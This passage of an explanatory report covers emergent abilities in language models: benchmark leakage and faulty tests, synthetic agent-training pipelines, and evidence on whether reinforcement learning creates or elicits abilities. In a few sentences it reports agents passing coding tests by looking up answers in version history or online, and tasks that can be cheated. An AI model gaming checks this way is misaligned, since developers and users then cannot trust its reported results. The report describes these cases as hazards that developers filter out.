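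If they are right, many of the 137 catalogued emergent abilities are one ability, in-context learning (learning from examples in the prompt), that shows up on many tests. That would leave fewer jumps to explain, but in-context learning would still need an explanation. Berti and colleagues doubt that the result holds for later models. OpenAI's o3, for instance, scored 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions.

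### One model that could play chess

In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a model for ordinary text that turned out to play chess well. *Debunking the Chessboard* puts its rating at around 1750 on the Elo scale used in competitive chess, although it made illegal moves in 16% of games. The versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in ChatGPT were much less reliable at chess. On a graph of model releases, chess skill would have appeared suddenly in GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct but been missing from GPT-4, a generally stronger model.

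The best documentation of chess in OpenAI's training data is for GPT-4. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) states in an appendix that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in standard notation, all between players rated 1800 or higher. It is reasonable to guess that GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct trained on similar games, but the appendix does not cover that model. One commenter in a discussion started by Rauno guesses that 1% to 4% of OpenAI's training documents are chess games.

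Even a very small language model can learn chess from chess games alone. *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* describes a model with 50 million parameters, trained on a few million games, that reached 1300 Elo within a day and 1500 a few days later.

However, GPT-4 was also trained on chess games, so data cannot be the whole explanation. Many of its losses to GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct came from illegal moves, and better prompts might have prevented some of those moves. Willison (2024) reports on experiments by the blogger Dynomight, in which giving a model three worked examples greatly improved its play. Asking the model to repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next one also helped. Some of the apparent jump therefore came from differences in how easily users could get the models to show their ability.

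GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct did more than recall chess games it had memorized. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) played a few dozen games against it in positions that had never occurred online, and it still played remarkably well. But its skill depended on the game looking normal. On chess puzzles, it did only half as well when Carlini replaced the original game's moves with a bizarre but legal series that led to the same position. It may have been imitating weak players or have lost track of the board.

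### o3 and the ARC-AGI puzzles

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. It is unrelated to ARC Challenge. The designers wanted to measure how well a system adapts to new problems. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that a preview of o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, and called this "a genuine breakthrough".

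OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested o3 model on 75% of the public training tasks, but gave no further details. An OpenAI employee said that these tasks were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that OpenAI did no ARC-specific fine-tuning afterward. The benchmark's rules allow training on the public tasks, and the score came from 100 separate tasks that were not public, so o3 had not been trained on the tasks used to score it. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could say how much it had helped.

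GPT-4o may also be the wrong baseline. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* reports that entrants in the 2024 ARC Prize competition generated extra training puzzles to fine-tune their models, and the best accuracy rose to about 55%. A large combination of entries reached 81% on the competition's private tasks. Compared with those systems, o3's score looks much less like a jump, though o3 was a general model and they were built only for ARC-AGI.

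The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 gives a rough idea of the effect of training on the task. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI had not directly trained it on ARC-AGI, though it had probably been exposed to some of the public tasks indirectly. It scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, keeping between half and two-thirds of the preview's gain over GPT-4o. The released model also differed in other ways and used less computation per puzzle, so the lack of direct training does not explain the whole drop from the preview's score. On ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but more complex rules, it scored under 3%.

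### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects, was for a time the standard test of AI coding. The model writes a fix for each issue, and unit tests check whether it works. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026 with *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

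One reason was leakage, since models had seen some of the problems in training, and another was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the tasks and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those faulty tasks make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark, while the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The two faults reinforce each other, because when a test accepts only the original programmer's version of a fix, a model that remembers that version has an advantage over one that solves the problem independently. A gain among the highest scores could therefore reflect better memory as easily as better programming.

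OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. Scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since examined that benchmark too. The 57-point rise could come from better models, practice on similar tasks or leaks, and the scores alone do not show how much each contributed.

### How far practice carries

Developers can make a good case for practice, because training on a kind of task is how anyone gets better at it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became a normal way to prepare. The researchers likewise propose giving every model the same practice before a test. In a follow-up paper, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo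 and Hardt (2025) found that this makes model rankings much more similar across benchmarks.

Giving models the same training on a task makes comparisons fairer, but someone choosing a model for real work needs to know how well its existing training transfers. It transfers easily to new questions in the same format. After newer and older models were trained on MMLU-style questions, the gaps between them on the multiple-choice versions of ARC Challenge and HellaSwag fell to 1.4 and 0.9 points. Training transfers less well to harder questions. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles, and the average score across all puzzles improved, but the score on hard ones did not.

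Training on programming tasks like those in SWE-bench should help most with similar work, which Brand and Denain of the research group Epoch AI describe as simple bug fixes in familiar projects. Even in this kind of work, a fix can pass the tests and still not be good enough to accept. In March 2026, METR asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them.

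## How does targeted training data produce tool use and agentic ability?

A model can generate some of its own training data for tool use. In *Toolformer* (2023), Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues at Meta had GPT-J, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, insert calls to a calculator, a Wikipedia search engine and three other tools into ordinary text. They ran each call and kept it only if the result made the following words easier to predict. After fine-tuning on the text with these calls, the model could choose when to use a tool. It scored 40.4% on one set of arithmetic word problems, compared with 7.5% for the original GPT-J and 14.0% for GPT-3, which is 26 times as large. When the team repeated the training on smaller models, tools hardly helped those below about 775 million parameters, so the ability had a size threshold even though it was trained deliberately.

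Toolformer's calls were single requests with short answers, whereas a modern agent may make hundreds of calls that depend on one another. Pretraining data usually includes almost no agent interactions, according to NVIDIA's *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, so developers create them.

### Inventing tools, tasks and users

The first step is to collect many tool descriptions, which specify what each tool does and what inputs it needs. For Kimi K2, a model released in July 2025, the Chinese developer Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real descriptions from GitHub and generated over 20,000 synthetic ones, starting from broad fields such as financial trading and robot control and working down to specific applications. *SynthTools* (2025) uses only invented tools. Its dataset has 73,883 of them across 6,800 environments and 100 fields, with 79,925 tasks that a program can check.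 A language model generates the tools' responses in place of working software, and the pipeline discards tools that the model cannot simulate reliably.

*Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulator that writes tasks with explicit success criteria at three levels of difficulty. Easy tasks require a single tool, medium tasks require several tools that depend on each other, and hard tasks require a long series of steps with branches and recovery from errors. A second simulator plays a user who changes the requirements along the way and asks follow-up questions about intermediate results.

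How the tools fit together matters as well as their number. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which researchers trained the same model by the same procedure on 1,000 example attempts. The model succeeded on 12.83% of the tasks in AutomationBench, a test of office work, when each training environment contained a single service, and on 33.33% when the environments combined several services.

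### Attempts, filters and rewards

An agent then attempts each task, and the developer keeps a full record of what it did, called a trajectory. Attempts at computer work need a sandbox, an isolated computer where the agent can run commands without damaging anything. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes the Chinese developer DeepSeek's sandbox system, reports that a single job can need up to 32,000 sandboxes. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (July 2026) has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its reinforcement learning used 51 million sandboxes, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

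Many attempts are useless or misleading, so developers filter them. For Kimi K2, Moonshot had a language model check each simulated tool-use trajectory against a list of criteria and kept only the successful ones. For programming tasks, developers can use a test suite instead, but an agent may pass by finding the solution in the project's version history or on the internet. NVIDIA's team removed such trajectories, along with unfinished attempts and ones in which the agent kept inspecting the same files.

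The tasks themselves can be faulty. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how one agent builds a coding task in a container, tests it and deletes anything that would give away the answer. Several other agents then attempt the task, and another inspects it and their trajectories for factual errors, checks that do not match the instructions, and ways to cheat. DeepSeek also turns failures that its employees report into new training environments.

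The model first learns from the surviving trajectories by imitation, predicting each next token as in pretraining. Developers usually count only the agent's own tokens in the loss and leave out the tools' replies. When NVIDIA's team included the replies, the model later scored 27.5% on SWE-bench Verified instead of 37.8%. Tool replies are often long and noisy (file listings, error logs), and learning to predict them may take capacity away from learning what to do. Imitation by itself can produce substantial tool-use ability. Solar Open scored 60 points on τ²-bench, a test of customer service with tools, after training only on simulated data, without dedicated reinforcement learning.

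Reinforcement learning comes last. In the method that *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes, the model attempts each task several times, and every attempt i receives a reward R_i. The training signal for that attempt is

A_i = R_i − mean(R)

where the mean covers all attempts at the same task. If two attempts out of eight succeed and success earns 1 point, each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. If all eight fail, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

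This is why imitation comes first. The model needs to succeed occasionally before rewards can tell it anything. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, tried reinforcement learning directly on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. On a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, its score went from 5.3% to 1.0%. A copy that had first imitated software-repair trajectories scored 23.7%, and reinforcement learning raised this to 35.7%. (The next section asks whether such training adds abilities or brings out existing ones.)

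### How DeepSeek built its environments

DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, learned from about 85,000 agent tasks of four kinds.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Environment | Source of the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | real | synthetic |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | real | existing material |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | real | existing material |
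| Other tool use | 4,417 | synthetic | synthetic |

For the software tasks, DeepSeek collected millions of pairs of issues and pull requests from GitHub. An issue reports a problem, and the paired pull request proposes a code change to fix it. An agent installed each project and ran its tests. DeepSeek accepted the resulting environment only if the human programmer's fix made at least one failing test pass and caused no passing test to fail.

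An agent built both the 4,417 synthetic tasks and the 1,827 environments they come from. In one task, a user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction, and the spending limit for the second day depends on the price of that night's hotel. To make such a task, the agent gathers data on hotels and attractions, puts it in a database and writes tools for querying it, such as one that lists all hotels in a city. It then writes an easy task, a program that solves it and a program that checks the answer. The solving program may access the data only through the tools, which ensures that an agent using those tools can also solve the task. Once the solution passes the check, the agent makes the task harder and repeats these steps, adding tools where necessary.

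DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. A task with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of passing this filter, and one with a 0.1% success rate has a 10% chance. The filter therefore removes most tasks that would give no training signal, as well as broken ones. The remaining tasks were still hard. On a random sample of 50, the model that had generated them succeeded 12% of the time, and GPT-5 succeeded 62% of the time.

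To test whether this practice transferred, DeepSeek took a version of V3.2 that had learned only by imitation and trained it with reinforcement learning on the synthetic tasks alone. The model improved substantially on τ²-bench and on two other tool-use tests, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, whose tools and environments were new to it. V3.2-Exp, an earlier model whose reinforcement learning with tools covered only search and code, did not improve on these tests. Practice with a wide range of invented tools seems to have taught the model something general that 75,000 search and programming tasks did not, though the comparison is imperfect because V3.2-Exp may have differed in other ways.

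The finished model scored 45.9% on MCP-Universe, close to GPT-5's 47.9%, and 38.0% on MCP-Mark, where GPT-5 scored 50.9%. DeepSeek attributes part of the shortfall to the model repeatedly checking its work until it fills its context window.

### One model before and after

Raoof and colleagues offer a cleaner test because they trained an existing model on 100,000 trajectories using only imitation, and published the data. The tasks came from four sources: two collections of GitHub-style software issues, questions from a computer help site, and questions about a cryptocurrency platform. Every model below started as Qwen3-32B.

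| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 29.1% | 54.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 7.5% | 26.2% |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 28.9% | 32.4% |
| BFCL-Parity (calling functions) | 68.3% | 85.9% |
| MedAgentBench (healthcare) | 6.8% | 47.8% |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 9.7% | 23.6% |
| FinanceAgent (finance) | 9.3% | 44.0% |

The team used the first two tests while choosing its data and ran the other five only at the end. Gains on the unseen tests ranged from 3.5 points on code editing to 41 points in healthcare. None of the four sources was about medicine, so the model probably learned agent skills, such as issuing valid commands and continuing until the task was done. Qwen3 may already have had much of the medical and financial knowledge it needed. If so, its low starting scores understated that knowledge, just as small models'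 tendency to choose option A hid their knowledge on MMLU questions.

*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) separates the two kinds of competence more directly by presenting the same optimisation problems in two forms. The written form includes all the information in the prompt, while the interactive form requires the model to obtain it from an environment. Before training, scores averaged 0.758 lower on the interactive form. Training on generated environments cut the difference to 0.177, while scores on the written form stayed close to the maximum. The model could already solve the problems and mainly had to learn how to obtain the information.

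### Which data, which ability

The choice of training tasks largely determines which abilities improve. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources of tasks by training a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 trajectories from each. The copies scored between 0% and 32.3% on the SWE-bench sample, compared with 5.3% for the model before this training. The highest score came from training on SWE-smith, whose tasks involve repairing bugs deliberately introduced into real software projects. On Terminal-Bench, the SWE-smith model scored only 6.4%. A model trained on questions from the computer help site scored 10.9% on Terminal-Bench but 13.3% on the SWE-bench sample. Someone who didn't know what data the two models were trained on could mistake these differences for a breakthrough in programming by one and in system administration by the other.

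*TrajLong* (2026) reports a similar split in mid-training. With the same number of tokens and the same later training, web-search trajectories helped more on a test of combining information across long texts, while programming trajectories helped more on two tests of software repair.

The training tasks that most resemble the test aren't always the most useful. Raoof and colleagues compared eight sources of tasks for the reinforcement learning stage, and the best consisted of small programming puzzles with solutions of about 20 lines. Although the puzzles don't require searching through a project or changing several files, training on them raised the model's score on the SWE-bench sample from 23.7% to 35.7%. Reinforcement learning on SWE-smith repairs raised it to only 24.3%. With the puzzles, the model learned to replace long loops of thinking and searching with a short routine of exploring,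 editing and submitting. The starting model had already been trained to imitate SWE-smith trajectories, so it may have had less to learn from further repairs.

A stronger teacher model does not guarantee better training data. GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of five models on the benchmarks, but students trained on its trajectories did worst. They scored 3.8% on Terminal-Bench, while students trained on trajectories from GLM-4.7, an older and weaker model, scored 8.6%.

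### Code and agent transcripts before post-training

Targeted data can also be added much earlier, during pretraining. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Aryabumi and colleagues pretrained models with and without code. Adding code raised scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% in relative terms and multiplied scores on programming tasks by about 12. So code in pretraining has a large effect on programming and a modest one elsewhere, at least in models with under 3 billion parameters.

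For its mid-training experiments, NVIDIA's team further trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a base model with 30 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens. Most of these were natural records of software work, such as whole projects, pull requests and build logs. One version also included agent trajectories, which the team limited to 10–15% of the mixture. Every version then went through the same imitation training.

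| Test | No mid-training | Without trajectories | With trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 59.7% | 60.5% | 63.5% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 55.9% | 57.1% | 59.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 22.9% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from the small share of trajectories. Each result comes from a single run, and the team warns that differences of one or two points may be noise, so it is unclear whether the natural data helps on these tests.

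The gain was much larger when the model worked in a different harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Across six harnesses, the average score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 48.1% without mid-training to 49.9% with natural data only and 59.8% with trajectories. The gain was 3.8 points in the harness from the first comparison, but 19 points in OpenAI's Codex. Codex and at least three of the other harnesses had also supplied training trajectories, so much of this gain comes from practice across more harnesses rather than transfer to an entirely new one.

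Mid-training a larger, 120-billion-parameter model on 280 billion tokens raised its score on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks written from scratch, from 11.7% to 15.7%. Its scores on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro fell by 1.1 and 2.1 points. These losses did not appear after a shorter round of imitation training, and the team does not regard them as a consistent effect.

### Gradual in training, sudden on release

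More data mostly brings gradual gains. NVIDIA's team continued mid-training the smaller model and tested it at several points, each time after the same imitation training:

| Mid-training tokens | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.7% | 55.8% | 32.0% |
| 100 billion | 64.1% | 57.4% | 34.9% |
| 200 billion | 64.3% | 59.7% | 35.8% |
| 300 billion | 63.5% | 62.0% | 36.3% |
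| 500 billion | 64.5% | 62.8% | 35.5% |

*Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports that agentic performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of mid-training tokens, up to 340 billion. Going from 3.4 to 34 billion tokens would then improve performance as much as going from 34 to 340 billion. A developer's first large addition of agent data should therefore help more than later additions of the same size. In *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025), the loss on agent trajectories during later fine-tuning fell steadily as the amount of earlier agent data grew, from 0.866 with none to 0.795 with 315 billion tokens.

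Scores can stop improving when a training set runs out of new tasks. Raoof and colleagues first enlarged their dataset by collecting more attempts at the same tasks, and scores levelled off between 31,600 and 100,000 trajectories. The smallest source contained only 997 different problems. When the team had a language model rewrite these into more than 21,000 versions, scores kept rising over the same range, by 7.7 points on the SWE-bench sample and 5.0 on Terminal-Bench. A developer who adds new tasks after a plateau could see progress resume quite suddenly.

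The sharpest change in these experiments came from adding edit histories, a kind of data that had been missing. LoCoDiff tests whether a model can reconstruct a file after a long series of edits. Before mid-training, Nemotron Lightning reconstructed no files exactly. In a separate comparison, the team trained two copies on 10 billion tokens each. The copy whose mixture was half edit histories reconstructed 29.8% of files exactly, and the other reconstructed 1.3%. Exact-match scoring exaggerates the contrast, but a partial-credit measure of how much the output differed from the correct file also fell, from 0.507 to 0.150. On a graph of model releases, this would look like an emergent ability, although it took only about 5 billion tokens of edit histories.

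Users don't see the intermediate checkpoints. Imitation and reinforcement learning together raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the SWE-bench sample from 5.3% to 35.7%, and a company that released only the first and last versions would appear to have made one large leap. Releases also bundle separate improvements. DeepSeek trained specialist models for six areas, including mathematics, agentic coding and search, then used their output to train the single model it released, so users got the gains from all six at once. The change will feel even more abrupt if the combined gains make an agent good enough that delegating a job to it saves time.

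### What outsiders cannot know

Even developers who publish their models' parameters reveal little about their training data. According to Raoof and colleagues, the DeepSeek-V4 paper has more than 50 pages but covers the training data in two paragraphs. Other reports give token counts. Zhipu mid-trained GLM-5 on about 1.55 trillion tokens, of which 160 billion came from roughly 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests. Alibaba mid-trained Qwen3-Coder-Next on trillions of tokens, including 600 billion from whole projects in 370 programming languages.

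Outsiders usually do not know how many environments a closed model such as Claude or GPT practised in, how closely these resembled the public benchmarks, or which tasks the developer discarded. They also cannot train the same base model without the targeted data, which would be the decisive experiment. Testing a model on newly invented tools can show whether a skill transfers, but not whether it came from targeted practice, because DeepSeek's synthetic environments show that such practice can also produce skills that transfer. Anyone can measure how reliably Claude Opus 4.5 fixes software, but only Anthropic could find out how much of that reliability came from more environments, better filtering or a stronger base model.

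## Does reinforcement learning create abilities or bring out what was there?

Reinforcement learning helped Raoof and colleagues' small Qwen model only after it had learned by imitation to succeed some of the time, which leaves open what the rewards add. If they only make rare successes common, the model already had the ability, and an apparent jump means that earlier tests gave it too few attempts. The ability is new if the rewards lead the model to solutions it could not have found before.

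### One training step

The best-documented case is R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes how DeepSeek skipped the imitation stage and applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters.

In each training step, the model receives 32 questions with known answers, such as competition mathematics problems, and writes 16 answers to each. A program rewards answers for being correct and for following the required format, but does not evaluate the quality of the reasoning. To score an answer, the method subtracts the average reward for the same question from the answer's reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Rare outcomes therefore count for more. If all 16 answers have the right format but only two are correct, each correct answer scores +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. If 14 are correct, each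 correct answer scores +0.38 and each wrong one −2.65. DeepSeek-V3.2's later training also subtracts the average reward, but does not divide by the standard deviation.

The update then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The method limits how far a single update can push a token's probability, and it penalises the model for drifting from a recent copy of itself. DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps, or about 5.3 million answers.

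In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from its own attempts and their rewards, whereas in imitation training it can learn from solutions better than its own. Many researchers therefore doubt that reinforcement learning can add anything new.

### R1-Zero and the "aha moment"

During training, R1-Zero's average score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. With a majority vote over several answers, it reached 86.7%. (The average that DeepSeek first reported was 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).)

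Some of this gain came suddenly, at step 8,200, because DeepSeek had just doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Both scores and answer lengths jumped. On MATH, an easier set of problems, accuracy quickly reached 90–95% on the easier levels, while on the hardest level it climbed from about 55% to 90% over the course of training.

DeepSeek drew more attention to a change in how the model reasoned. Partway through training, a version of R1-Zero interrupted its own algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and began to check its steps. Words associated with reflection, such as "mistake" and "verify", gradually became five to seven times as common. But "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The length limit doubled at about that time, which may have contributed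 to the spike.

The base model could already correct itself before any reinforcement learning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 MATH questions and found a fair amount of self-correction, including the words "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero corrected itself more often, but its answers with self-correction were not necessarily more accurate. DeepSeek says the base model's pretraining data contained a good deal of mathematical and programming text with worked reasoning, and that some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models.

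Longer answers are not clear evidence of a new ability either. The training method divides each answer's effect by its length, so each token in a wrong 10,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty given to each token in a wrong 1,000-token answer. Liu and colleagues point out that this can make wrong answers longer even if the model's reasoning has not improved.

They also found that reinforcement learning can produce a large gain by restoring an ability the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests when it received only the question. When the instructions that DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero were added, the average fell to 0.0%. A team that started training with those instructions would see reward rise steeply, but much of the rise would come from recovering an ability that the prompt had suppressed.

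### One success in a hundred attempts

To find out whether a model had an ability before training, researchers can give it many attempts at each problem. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice p is unknown, so researchers sample n answers, count the number c that are correct, and estimate

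pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the probability that a random choice of k answers contains no correct one. If one answer in 100 is correct, for example, the estimate for pass@10 is 10%, because a random ten of the hundred have a 10% chance of including it.

Suppose a model solves a type of problem in 1% of attempts, and training raises this to 90%. On an ordinary test with one attempt per problem, the ability looks new. But the untrained model already had a 63% chance of solving such a problem at least once in 100 attempts (pass@100), and a 92% chance in 256 attempts (pass@256). Training has made an existing ability reliable, which matters a great deal to users.

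Reinforcement learning can lower pass@k while raising the average score. Suppose a model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes those rates to 90% and zero. The average score rises from 6% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

### When base models overtake

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most of the mathematics comparisons used Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds.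 On the Minerva mathematics test, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than the trained one at 128 attempts.

In one experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it during training on those problems and 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
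|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model's score on the training problems quadrupled, while the share of problems it could solve at all fell slightly. After step 150, most further progress was limited to the training problems.

A model that answers a mathematics question hundreds of times may get the right number by luck. The team therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the untrained model gave at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program must pass a whole set of tests.

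Before reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. The original model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the team checked this on only two problems.

Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts. So the small model had the capacity to solve more problems, given a stronger model's solutions to learn from.

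The evidence that reinforcement learning failed to expand the range of problems these models could solve is stronger than the evidence that it narrowed that range. Yue and colleagues tried six versions of the training method, and three of them left pass@256 on the new problems a fraction of a point above the base model's 69.1%. The longest run in the table also had only 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, and they leave open whether much more training would change the result.

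The debate was still going in October 2026. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares several explanations by intervening on a base model as it works on hard competition problems. In its subtitle, the paper attributes the gain to "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make". This falls between the two positions, since a model could write nearly all of a solution unaided and still need training to make the choices the solution depends on.

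### Starting from zero

A sceptic can argue that the training method itself can produce sudden gains, because a model learns nothing from a question if all 16 of its answers are wrong. With a success rate of one in 1,000, only 1.6% of groups of 16 answers contain a success. That share rises to 15% at a success rate of one in 100, and to 81% at one in ten. Each success makes further successes more likely, which gives the model more to learn from. The reward can therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly, even though the method never changes.

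In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for an ability that a model lacked before reinforcement learning. They built DELTA, a collection of artificial programming problems, some of which use a language that no model could have seen in pretraining. Those problems are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The team invented a written notation for the factories and created new puzzles. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a given sequence of colours.

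The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in this family, even with 128 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only fully correct programs made no progress, as the sceptics would expect. The team then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This reward rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. Each step included 768 programs, so at that rate a fully correct one would appear less than once every 13 steps.

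That was apparently enough for the model to keep learning when the team switched back to rewarding only fully correct programs. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then rose sharply. The finished model solved every test puzzle in the family at least once in 128 attempts. Scoring only complete solutions may have made the change look more abrupt than it was, but it cannot explain the rise from no successes in 12,800 attempts to near-perfect accuracy.

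The team calls this grokking. Unlike in the modular-addition network, however, performance on the training problems was itself near zero before the jump.

Partial credit did not work on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where the model passed slightly more test cases but never wrote a fully correct program. Practice on other puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if they were related. After training on basic puzzles and then on a family about matching colour patterns, the model went on to master the original family. Practice on an equally difficult family, which treats the colours as digits of a number, did not help.

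Sun and colleagues also report that ProRL, which used unusually prolonged reinforcement learning, expanded the range of puzzles a model could solve in which letters form two-dimensional shapes. As in DELTA, the starting model did poorly on these tasks. Yue and colleagues had mostly tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily.

The starting model failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle, but it might still have been able to write a correct program, perhaps once in 100,000 attempts. In practice, an ability that rare is little different from a missing one, since nobody testing the model would have found it.

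### Combining known skills

A new ability may be a new combination of old skills. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It solves the whole problem in about one attempt in a million, so 128 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training on shorter problems raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model solves the long problem 36% of the time. Its pass@128 rises from almost zero to almost 100%, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

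*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates abilities in roughly this way, by making the model better at subtasks it can already solve and building longer chains of reasoning from them. If so, the two sides disagree partly about what counts as creating an ability, because the same training brings out skills the model already had and combines them into an ability it lacked.

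A model may have all the skills a task requires and still not know how to combine them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2026), Yuan, Chen and colleagues studied whether reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills. According to *Select and Improve* (2026), they showed that it can if the model already has the individual skills.

*Select and Improve* found a stricter condition. In its experiments, reinforcement learning improved a model's skill at combining steps only if the model already had some. The problems chained together several calculations in a finite number system, each using the result of the one before. When the model had first imitated solutions to two-part problems, reinforcement learning greatly improved its performance on problems with three to five parts. When it had learned only the separate calculations, the same reinforcement learning brought no improvement.

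The type of task also matters. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill separately, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both. In a part of DELTA where models write programs that simulate bouncing balls, however, the trained model succeeded on 60–70% of unseen combinations, up from almost none. For example, after practising moving containers and gravity separately, it could simulate both together.

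Sun and colleagues think programs are easier to combine because a model can merge two pieces of code, whereas the mathematics problems require a new line of reasoning. The model's new skill had limits even in programming. It got 70–85% of basic simulations right and 50–75% of slightly harder ones, but under 10% of hard ones. Its accuracy stayed near zero on simulations with qualitatively different motion, such as a ball that repeats its path exactly.

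A developer who wants a model to combine skills should probably train it on combinations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks. The paper applies this to tool use, where calling a calendar or a database is easier than chaining several calls so that each uses the previous result. This may help explain why, in the AutomationBench result, training in environments with several services produced much better office agents than training in environments with one.

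### When each side is right

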